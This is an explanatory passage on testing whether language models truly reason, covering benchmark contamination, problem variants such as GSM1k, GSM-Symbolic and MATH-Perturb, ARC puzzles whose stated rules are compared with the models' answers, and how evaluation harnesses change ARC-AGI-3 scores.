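They describe these combined scores as exploratory and warn against relying on the exact values. The second task also has more requirements, so a lower score on it may not be due to unfamiliar symbols. Neither task has an ordinary version to compare it with, as base-nine addition has in base ten, so the scores can't measure how much a model's performance drops when a familiar rule changes.

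Evidence from Qwen3, a 2025 model, suggests that reasoning at length can make an unfamiliar rule much easier to follow. It does not show that the drop in accuracy when the rule changes has disappeared, and one mid-sized model is a weak basis for conclusions about the leading models of 2026. A more direct test would give a reasoning model the same number of sums in base ten and base nine, with equal space to reason and no code. Longer numbers would make the test harder to pass by luck or by remembering common sums. In 2023, GPT-4's accuracy on four-digit sums was 83% in base ten and 15% in base nine.

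## Tests that change the wording, numbers or source of a problem

A model may fail to add in base nine only because the new rule makes the task harder. A less demanding test keeps the rules and changes details such as the objects and numbers. Someone who can work out the cost of six apples at 40 cents each can also work out the cost of seven pears at 30 cents each. If a model solves the first problem but not the second, it may have remembered the first answer.

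The pear question is an item variant, a changed version of a test problem that a general method should still solve. Different changes can expose different shortcuts:

| Change | Test | What a drop in accuracy may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New problems of similar difficulty | GSM1k | Memory of the published problems, or training aimed at them |
| New names, numbers or irrelevant details in an old problem | GSM-Symbolic, the Alice problem | A method that works only with certain wording or numbers |
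| A small edit that makes the usual method fail | MATH-Perturb | Use of a familiar method without checking that it fits |

### Newly written problems

GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, is a benchmark of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that need only the four basic operations. In one problem, someone sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver must work out how many pages he writes in a year (the answer is 624). The problems and answers have been online for years, so models may have trained on them. To measure the effect, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems.

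Paid writers produced the new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote another that needed a specified number of steps. Zhang and colleagues then discarded some problems so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people given 15 minutes for each test solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 new ones.

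These are some results from mid-2024. The last column shows results from a second prompt with different worked examples and a different answer format.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points | Change with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 | −2.3 |
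| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 | +0.6 |

The strongest models of the time scored essentially the same on the new problems as on GSM8K, but several smaller ones scored lower. Harder problems are unlikely to explain the lower scores, because they should have affected models with similar GSM8K scores about equally. Llama-2-70B and Phi-2 scored 55% and 57% on GSM8K, but Llama-2-70B lost 0.8 points on the new problems and Phi-2 lost 6.3. Phi-2 still solved half of the new problems, so it can't have relied only on remembered answers.

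A strong model might avoid a drop because its developers kept GSM8K out of the training data, or because it can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop, and its developers are unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

### Detecting contamination

Benchmark problems can get into training data when developers collect the benchmark's own files along with the rest of the web, or copies from blog posts and teaching materials. Developers may also train a model on sets of questions that include test items, sometimes deliberately.

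Anyone with access to the training data can search it for long runs of words that match the test. This misses paraphrases and translations, and many developers don't release the data. Another method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which tend to be higher for text it has trained on. Zhang and colleagues calculated, for each GSM8K problem,

(1/c) × Σ log p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>),

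where x<sub>i</sub> is the i-th piece of the text, p is the probability the model gives it after the preceding pieces, and c is the number of characters. Models with higher averages tended to have larger drops on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36.

The exceptions show that contamination and a drop in accuracy don't always occur together. The developers of the Llemma models found a few GSM8K problems in their training data, but those models had almost no drop. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, but gave the GSM8K text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on worked solutions exposed it to GSM8K's reasoning steps but not to the problems themselves. Developers can also inflate a score by training on similar problems or by releasing whichever version of a model does best on the benchmark.

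*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) used three other methods on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic and professional subjects. It tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. Newer models had overtaken these by March 2026, though the paper calls them frontier models.

Reddy and Karmakar first searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They counted a question as contaminated if the top results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and also the correct answer. They found that 13.8% were contaminated. The highest rate was 66.7%, in philosophy, but that is only six of nine questions. A question's presence on the web also doesn't prove that a model trained on it. They estimate that contamination added about 4 points to accuracy, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy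 by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than comparing accuracy on contaminated and clean questions.

In another experiment, GPT-4o reworded 100 questions in two ways. The models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% when it changed the wording throughout, and to 54.5% when it described the key people or things indirectly instead of naming them. This could mean that the models had relied on familiar wording, but GPT-4o may also have made some questions unclear, and the indirect descriptions added the step of working out who or what they referred to. GPT-4o scored 9 points higher on its own paraphrases than on the originals.

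In the remaining experiment, Reddy and Karmakar removed either a wrong answer option or one word from each question and asked models to fill the gap. Models reproduced the exact missing option 14% of the time and the missing word 47% of the time. After also counting partial matches for the options, Reddy and Karmakar concluded that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorization.

That figure is probably much too high. The 47% is compared with a baseline of about 0.002%, the chance of picking the right word at random from a whole vocabulary. But anyone who knows some history can complete "In what year did the French ___ begin?" without having seen the question. Running the same experiment on unpublished questions would show how often models can guess the missing text.

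DeepSeek-R1's results also look wrong. It answered 29% of the original questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and never reproduced a missing word. Reddy and Karmakar take this as a sign that it memorized the ideas in the questions but not the wording. It seems more likely that they extracted its answers incorrectly, because the same model scores 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

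The web search and the gap-filling both rank science and mathematics first and humanities last. The paper reports the same order for rewording, but rewording reduced accuracy by 20 points in ethics, a humanities subject, and by only 5 points in mathematics.

### New names and numbers

Suppose a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. Replacing the prices and times with variables turns this problem into a template, from which a computer can generate any number of versions with known answers. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) did this for 100 GSM8K problems, making 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 problems.

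GSM-Symbolic also includes harder versions of problems, with extra conditions. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A harder version lowers the price again to $0.30 after 25 minutes and takes 25% off bills over $10, so the call costs $18. Another set adds details that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

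| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models imitate steps they have seen in training rather than reason logically. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), a later study of changed numbers, similarly says earlier research has shown that language models only match complex patterns. The column for new names and numbers doesn't support this view of GPT-4o, whose accuracy barely changed.

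The irrelevant details had a much larger effect. Even with eight worked versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant detail, in the prompt, most models' accuracy did not recover. However, a reader could reasonably expect a detail in a school problem to matter. In one problem, the task is to find how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a person might subtract the donated items too. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people on these problems.

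### Sampling error and number size

A drop can also arise by chance. If a model gets 90% of 100 problems right, the standard error of its score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points. If a model has a true accuracy of 90% on two separate sets of 100 problems, its scores will differ by more than 4 points about a third of the time, and by more than 8 points about 5% of the time. GSM1k is more precise because it has 1,205 problems and the GSM8K test set has 1,319. At 90% accuracy, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

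GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 new versions, so a model's average on them is fairly precise, but its score on the original problems comes from only 100 questions. When Mirzadeh and colleagues first tested whether the drops in score were statistically significant, they treated the original score as exact. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that it has sampling error too. Mirzadeh and colleagues have since acknowledged that the drops are not statistically significant on Ivanova's assumptions.

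The paper also reports that 21 of the 25 models did unusually well on the original problems. This is weaker evidence than 25 independent results would be, because every model answered the same 100 problems. If the originals happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, nearly all the models would do worse on the new ones.

The scores on the 50 sets vary about as much as would be expected by chance. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores are more than 12 points apart, but 50 random scores with the same standard deviation, 3 points, typically span about 13. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a system that understands a problem should solve every version of it, so its scores should hardly vary.

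The spread in Gemma2-9B's scores shows that it was inconsistent. If a model solves a fraction p of the versions of a problem, that problem adds p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, to the variance of the model's score out of 100. Gemma2-9B's scores had a standard deviation of 3, or a variance of 9, so it must have solved some versions but not others for at least 9 / 0.25 = 36 of the 100 problems. But this doesn't show that it lacked a general method, because a careless student who knows the right method would also get some versions wrong.

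New numbers can also make a problem harder. Answers in GSM-Symbolic have three digits more often than those in GSM8K. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma2-9B's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. They consider this difference too small to matter, but in a problem with four calculations, it would lower the chance of getting them all right from 95.7% to 93.4%. Harder arithmetic could therefore account for about 2 of the 8 points that Gemma2-9B lost.

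### The Alice problem

Sampling error can't explain the results of a much simpler test by Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), reported in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. They asked models: "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They used four pairs of small numbers for N and M, and asked the question at least 30 times for each pair.

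The best models in the original experiment, all from 2024 or earlier, were GPT-4o (59% on average), Claude 3 Opus (51%) and GPT-4 (48%). Scores differed greatly between versions. GPT-4 was almost always right with one pair of numbers and almost always wrong with another. With 60 attempts at each version, a score near 50% would have a standard error of only 6.5 points.

Nezhurina and colleagues also asked three easier questions about the same family:

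- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? (N)
- How many siblings does Alice have? (N + M)
- How many girls are there in total? (M + 1)

Models that failed the original question did well on these, with little difference between versions. The last one requires the same sum as the original and requires counting Alice as a girl, so the failures can't come from trouble with arithmetic or reading the numbers. They seem to come from working out the family from her brother's point of view. It is unclear why this would depend on the numbers, and four versions are too few to show which numbers cause trouble.

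Reasoning models did better but still had difficulty with a version about male and female friends:

| Model | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

The last model failed almost every time, whatever numbers the question used. That suggests a consistent mistake, perhaps in how it interpreted the question. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70%, with only small differences between versions of the question. Nezhurina and colleagues can't rule out that both models were trained on similar questions, because OpenAI does not publish its training data.

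### Training on variants

Consistent success across variants can also mislead. A model could solve every version of the Alice problem by learning to add 1 to the number of sisters, without working out who belongs to the family. If the question were how many brothers Alice's brother has, the answer would be N − 1, and a model that had learned to add 1 would get it wrong.

Nezhurina and colleagues tested this possibility by training Llama 3.1 8B on many versions of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near 0 to near 100% on most versions, and it also did well when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on a closely related problem that mentioned both Alice and Bob. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after the original problem became public, showed the same pattern, though the researchers hadn't trained it on the problem. Its training data may have included the published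 problem, but only the Llama result shows directly that training on a template can produce this pattern.

Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 school mathematics problems with one extra condition. It became slightly better at new problems of that kind but worse at problems with two extra conditions.

Generating fresh numbers for every test gives only limited protection against contamination. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, argues that models can learn the form of a benchmark's questions as well as its particular items. He cites research comparing GPT-3 models on older and newer benchmarks, which attributed about 20 points of accuracy to this effect. He also cites SciEval, a science benchmark on which GPT-4 answered 65% of a fixed set of physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones. Fodor attributes the gap to contamination, but the gap measures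 contamination only if the two sets of questions are equally difficult.

### When the usual method no longer works

A variant can also test whether a model notices that a familiar method no longer applies. In one competition problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The probability that all three sit together is 10/120 = 1/12, since there are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 of those choices are three people in a row.

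In the edited version, the three give presentations in a random order, and the first presenter must be sitting next to the second, and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore be in the middle. This allows ten choices of seat and two orders for the neighbours, so 20 of the 720 possible orders meet the condition, a probability of 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of its ten mistakes, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

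*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has two variants, written by twelve doctoral students, of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of American high-school competition problems. The method that solves the original problem still works on the simple variant, but a small edit makes it fail on the hard variant. Both variants have different answers from the original, so a model can't pass by repeating a memorized answer.

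| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |

MetaMath's results are a clear sign of memorization. MetaMath solved 32% of the original problems from the portion of MATH that developers may train on, but only 7% of simple variants of those problems and 5% of the original problems from the test portion.

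The cause of the drops on the hard variants is less certain. Huang and colleagues designed these variants to need more advanced methods, so a model with no memorized methods would probably do worse on them too. To separate the explanations, they examined 20 of o1-mini's errors on problems where it had solved an easier version. They judged that 40% came from applying the old method or assumptions. If that share is typical, such errors affected about 8% of the hard variants, or roughly half of o1-mini's 16-point drop. With only 20 errors examined, the 40% has a margin of error of about 21 points.

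### Which drops have shrunk

By early 2025, the best models lost little or no accuracy when only the numbers in a problem changed. In 2024, Saurabh Srivastava and colleagues reported that models lost 58% to 80% of their accuracy when the numbers in MATH problems changed. Huang and colleagues found no comparable drop in newer models, and o1-mini lost no accuracy on their simple variants. GPT-4o had no measurable drop on GSM1k or GSM-Symbolic.

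The other drops had shrunk but not disappeared. On problems containing irrelevant details, GPT-4o scored 63% and o1-preview scored 77%. GPT-4o scored 28 points lower on hard variants of MATH problems than on the originals, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 14 points lower.

All these results come from models that are now several generations old, so they don't show how much the scores of the leading models of 2026 still drop. The original tests are less useful for measuring this because newer models may have trained on them. The GSM-Symbolic templates and the Alice problem are public, and Zhang and colleagues committed to releasing GSM1k by June 2025. Testing a newer model properly would require new problems and new kinds of variant, written after its training data was collected.

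## Abstract grid puzzles: accuracy compared with stated rules

Changing a problem is an indirect way to find out how a model solves it. A more direct way is to ask for the method along with the answer, as teachers often do with students. Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell, did this with three reasoning models in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They used grid puzzles from a simpler version of ARC, the benchmark for which Roitblat imagined a solver built from labelled patterns.

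### What ARC measures

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. It has 1,000 puzzles, 200 of which he kept private. Each puzzle shows pairs of grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the rule is to cut out the part inside the largest rectangle. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

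Chollet wanted to measure how well a solver works out unfamiliar rules with as little prior knowledge as possible, so he designed the puzzles to require only basic ideas that some psychologists think people are born with. He argued that this lets researchers fairly compare the general intelligence of AI systems and people.

Many rules fit any given set of demonstrations. Chollet's design assumes that a solver will prefer a simple combination of those basic ideas to a complicated one. A model that doesn't share this preference could find a rule that fits every demonstration but is unrelated to the one Chollet intended.

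In 2024 the ARC Prize, an annual contest, offered $600,000 for a program that solved more than 85% of 100 private puzzles. The best entry solved about 54%. Soon afterwards, Chollet and his colleagues tested a preview of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 100 other puzzles. It solved 76% at a low-effort setting and 88% at a high-effort setting. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

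People see the puzzles as coloured pictures, but models usually get them as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, such as 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red. The digits are arbitrary, so the solution to a puzzle should not depend on red having a larger digit than blue.

### One puzzle and three rules

Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues built the simpler version, ConceptARC, in 2023 around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, which makes 480 tasks. Each puzzle focuses on one concept, so the rule its designers intended is easier to identify.

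Beger and colleagues gave the tasks to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had one attempt per task and had to state the rule in words as well as produce the grid. For comparison, they used unpublished answers from Moskvichev's study, in which people recruited online saw the puzzles as images. They then sorted the rules by hand into three classes:

- Intended: the rule captures the concept behind the puzzle.
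- Unintended: the rule fits all the demonstrations but does not use the concept.
- Incorrect: the rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

Classifying the rules takes some judgement. When four members of the team independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on 85% of the rules on average.

In one puzzle, each input is a line of coloured cells and the output is a single cell. One person's rule was to pick the colour in the middle. o3 gave essentially the same rule, to return the middle element of the list. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often, put them in ascending order and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. These invented lines show how the two rules can agree:

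| Line of cells | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 4 8 4 4 | 8 | 8 (the only digit that appears once) |
| 2 5 7 | 5 | 5 (the second smallest of three) |
| 5 2 7 | 2 | 5 (the second smallest of three) |

Someone who saw only the first two lines could not tell which rule a solver was using. In the real puzzle, Claude's rule fitted every demonstration and gave the right answer on the test grid, so its answer was scored as correct. But the rule depends on the numerical order of digits that only stand for colours, so a person looking at the picture couldn't have used it. Gemini gave a very similar rule, and Beger and colleagues classed both as unintended.

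### Accuracy and rules on text

These are the percentages of correct grids at a medium-effort setting. In some runs, the models could write and execute Python code.

| Model | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

People solved 73% of the puzzles, slightly fewer than o3 did on text. Some of Claude's errors came from an auxiliary demand, the output format. It often gave the right grid in the wrong format, for example with commas between the rows. Counting those answers as correct raises its score on text without Python from 60.2% to 72.5%.

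The stated rules give a different picture. This table covers only correct grids, from the runs on text with Python:

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. If success requires both the right grid and the intended rule, o3's score falls from 75.6% to 55%. The human score falls from 73% to between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the unclear or missing rules were the intended ones. o3's small lead in accuracy therefore doesn't show that it found the intended concepts better than people did.

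### Whether an unintended rule matters

Beger and colleagues do not treat unintended rules as wrong, and a method that no person would use can still be general. The practical difference is in how well a rule works on a grid the solver has not seen. Their percentages are detailed enough to work this out for o3's runs on text with Python:

| Rule that o3 stated | Tasks | Correct grids |
|---|---|---|
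| Intended | 275 | 264 (96%) |
| Unintended | 137 | 76 (55%) |
| Incorrect | 65 | 23 (35%) |

Both intended and unintended rules fit all the demonstrations, but on the test grid the unintended rules succeeded only about 1.5 times as often as the incorrect ones. Unintended rules account for 61 of o3's 117 wrong grids. By the same calculation, Gemini's intended rules succeeded 95% of the time and its unintended rules 54%, while Claude's rates were 77% and 36%. Harder puzzles may explain some of the difference, since they could lead to both unintended rules and wrong grids. Still, for these models the class of a rule was a good guide to whether it would work on the next grid.

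Many of the unintended rules relied on the digits that represent colours. In one "above and below" puzzle, o3 had to spot a colour that was out of place. It chose the colour with the larger digit, which happened to be the right one in both demonstrations.

Other rules used a feature that usually goes with the concept. In one puzzle, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the shape with the lowest density, which is the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This often works because the shapes on top hide parts of the bottom one, but it would fail if the top shape were a thin hollow frame. Puzzles about such piles had the highest share of unintended rules, at 71% of the models' text rules that fitted the demonstrations.

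An incorrect rule can also produce the right output by luck. In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, the only two plausible outputs were a light blue line along the top and one down the right-hand side. A solver that noticed this could ignore the shapes' orientation and still be right about half the time.

### The same puzzles as images

When the models had to read the puzzles from images, accuracy underestimated how often they found the intended rule. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of tasks but produced the correct grid in only 29.2%. The gap was wider for Gemini, at 23.5% and 5.8%. Claude's figures were 14.4% and 6.9%.

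In about 94 of the 480 tasks, o3 stated the intended rule but got the grid wrong. That is more often than these gaps suggest, because o3 also got some grids right while stating a poor rule, and those tasks offset some of the failures when one percentage is subtracted from the other.

The most common problem was misreading the grid. Models often misjudged the number of rows and columns, put an object slightly out of place or matched a colour to the wrong digit. Beger and colleagues found errors of this kind in 49% of o3's image tasks and 77% of Gemini's. Python helped o3 because it let the model read the picture with image-processing software, whereas more reasoning without Python made little difference.

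If the aim is to measure abstract reasoning, reading the grid is a skill the task requires but isn't meant to test. Misreading the grid may not explain all of o3's shortfall, though. o3 stated the intended rule in 40% of image tasks, while people both stated it and drew the right grid in at least 54%. A model that misreads a demonstration may also miss the rule, so the stated rules can't fully separate errors in reading the grid from errors in reasoning.

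### How far to trust a stated rule

A model might find its answer in one way and describe another. To check this, Beger and colleagues asked whether each stated rule described the grid the model had produced, even if that grid was wrong. When the puzzles were given as text, the rule matched the grid in 98% of o3's answers and more than 90% of the other models', so the stated rules were generally related to the answers.

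However, a model could produce a grid by some other means and then look for a rule that fits it, as people sometimes do when asked to explain a hunch. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell calls stated rules only a first approximation to an account of how a model reaches its answers. A better test would use new grids on which the stated and intended rules give different answers. If Claude really picks the second smallest digit, it should answer 5 for the line 5 2 7.

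A model's stated rule also changes from one attempt to the next. When each model tried 48 of the tasks three times, its rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. The overall percentages hardly changed between attempts, so the results describe how often a model uses each kind of rule rather than a fixed method for each puzzle. Across its four text settings, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the 480 tasks, so it could find more of the intended rules than it used on any single run.

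The comparison with people is limited because Moskvichev's team collected no rules for wrong answers, and about 19% of the rules for correct answers were unclear or missing. If all of that 19% were unintended or incorrect, the human share of such rules would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as o3's. This is unlikely, since only about 9% of the classifiable rules were unintended or incorrect, but the size of the difference remains uncertain.

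People also saw colours, while the models got digits. People given digits might have used some of the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that other researchers had credited models with humanlike abstraction based on their scores with the same digit input, and that they are challenging that inference. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that people would use fewer shortcuts than the models if given the same input.

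o3's image results suggest that the text format is not the whole cause. With images and Python, 30% of its correct grids still came with an unintended or incorrect rule. But Python can turn an image back into numbers, so this isn't a clean comparison either.

All three models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so their percentages are out of date. The same method would still work on any model that can state a rule.

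### Symbols instead of digits

If models rely on the digits, replacing the digits should lower their accuracy. Beger and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment with GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. They took the public evaluation puzzles from the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, and from its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. They replaced each digit with a symbol (for example, 0 became !, 1 became ? and 4 became #) and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged.

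| Puzzles | Run | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 1 | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2 | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2 | 23.5% | 13.5% |

On ARC-AGI-1, repeating the test with the same code changed the score by about 4 points, while replacing the digits lowered it by about 14 points both times, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence from ARC-AGI-2 is weaker, with drops of 6 and 10 points.

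Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC puzzles has overfitted models such as GPT-5.2 to the standard digits. This is plausible, because the public puzzles have been online in this form for years. But rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read, for instance if its software groups neighbouring symbols into one unit. Using punctuation also removes a hint, since the digit 0 suggests that black cells are empty.

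A useful control would keep the digits but shuffle which colors they represent, so that 7 meant black and 0 meant green. If accuracy fell just as far, trouble with punctuation could not explain the drop. We should not assume the result, because replacing the digits with symbols in Lewis and Mitchell's digit matrices barely affected GPT-4's performance.

Whatever caused the drop, GPT-5.2 still solved about two-thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when the usual digits were replaced with a code it had probably never seen used for these puzzles, so most of its success didn't depend on the digits.

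### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the contest of the same name, has since moved from puzzles to games. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the first two versions of the benchmark as tests of passive fluid intelligence, because the solver gets all the information at the start. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver has to find the information by acting. Each environment is a turn-based, two-dimensional game with no instructions. The player must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

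The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions it takes. To set the standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. ARC Prize reports that people can solve every game, but this does not mean that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates an average human score of 48% on the public games, using ARC Prize's published game logs.

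A model can't play these games without a harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that controls what tools the model can use, what it remembers between requests and how it manages a long conversation. The same model can score very differently in two harnesses.

OpenAI investigated the official harness after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

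OpenAI changed both settings. Its version kept the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction, which means summarising a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. With no change to the model itself, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Its low score had partly reflected the difficulty of learning a game without access to its earlier reasoning.

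### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, on non-public games using two harnesses (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

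| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort as well as different harnesses. At the same level of effort, changing the harness changed the score by at least 36 points. With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected the score.

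It isn't clear which feature of the adapter was responsible. With effort set to none, there should be little reasoning to preserve, yet Astra still scored 96.7%. Running the games with only one of the two features on would help separate their effects.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. OpenAI had argued in July for tests that use such features, because its products use them.

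The higher score seems more informative about whether a model can learn new rules. Neither feature of the adapter supplies facts about the games, so Astra still had to discover their rules. The Standard score is more relevant to whether a model can decide for itself what to remember, because keeping hidden reasoning would remove part of what such a test is meant to measure.

A fair comparison between models uses the same harness for both. The Next Web notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. The Next Web also reports that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, went from scoring 30.2% to completing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia.

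The Next Web's main criticism is that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. It concedes that any developer can use the adapter's features. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves. They were responding to OpenAI's launch figures in general, five of which had changed after publication. Their criticism applies less to the two ARC-AGI-3 scores, because ARC Prize ran both sets of tests itself and published the results together.

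ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop also said the evidence for calling Astra AGI is lacking. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor to Astra on 17 November.

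### What Astra's notes add

ARC Prize also reports that Astra, with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded. Astra used too few actions to have relied on blind trial and error in the game itself, although it may have tried out many moves in its reasoning before making one.

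In the Standard harness, Astra wrote its notes in its own shorthand. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to plan a series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In another harness, which let it run programs, Astra wrote separate software for each game. For a maze with guards, it built a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened, which would be unnecessary if it were only retrieving stored answers.

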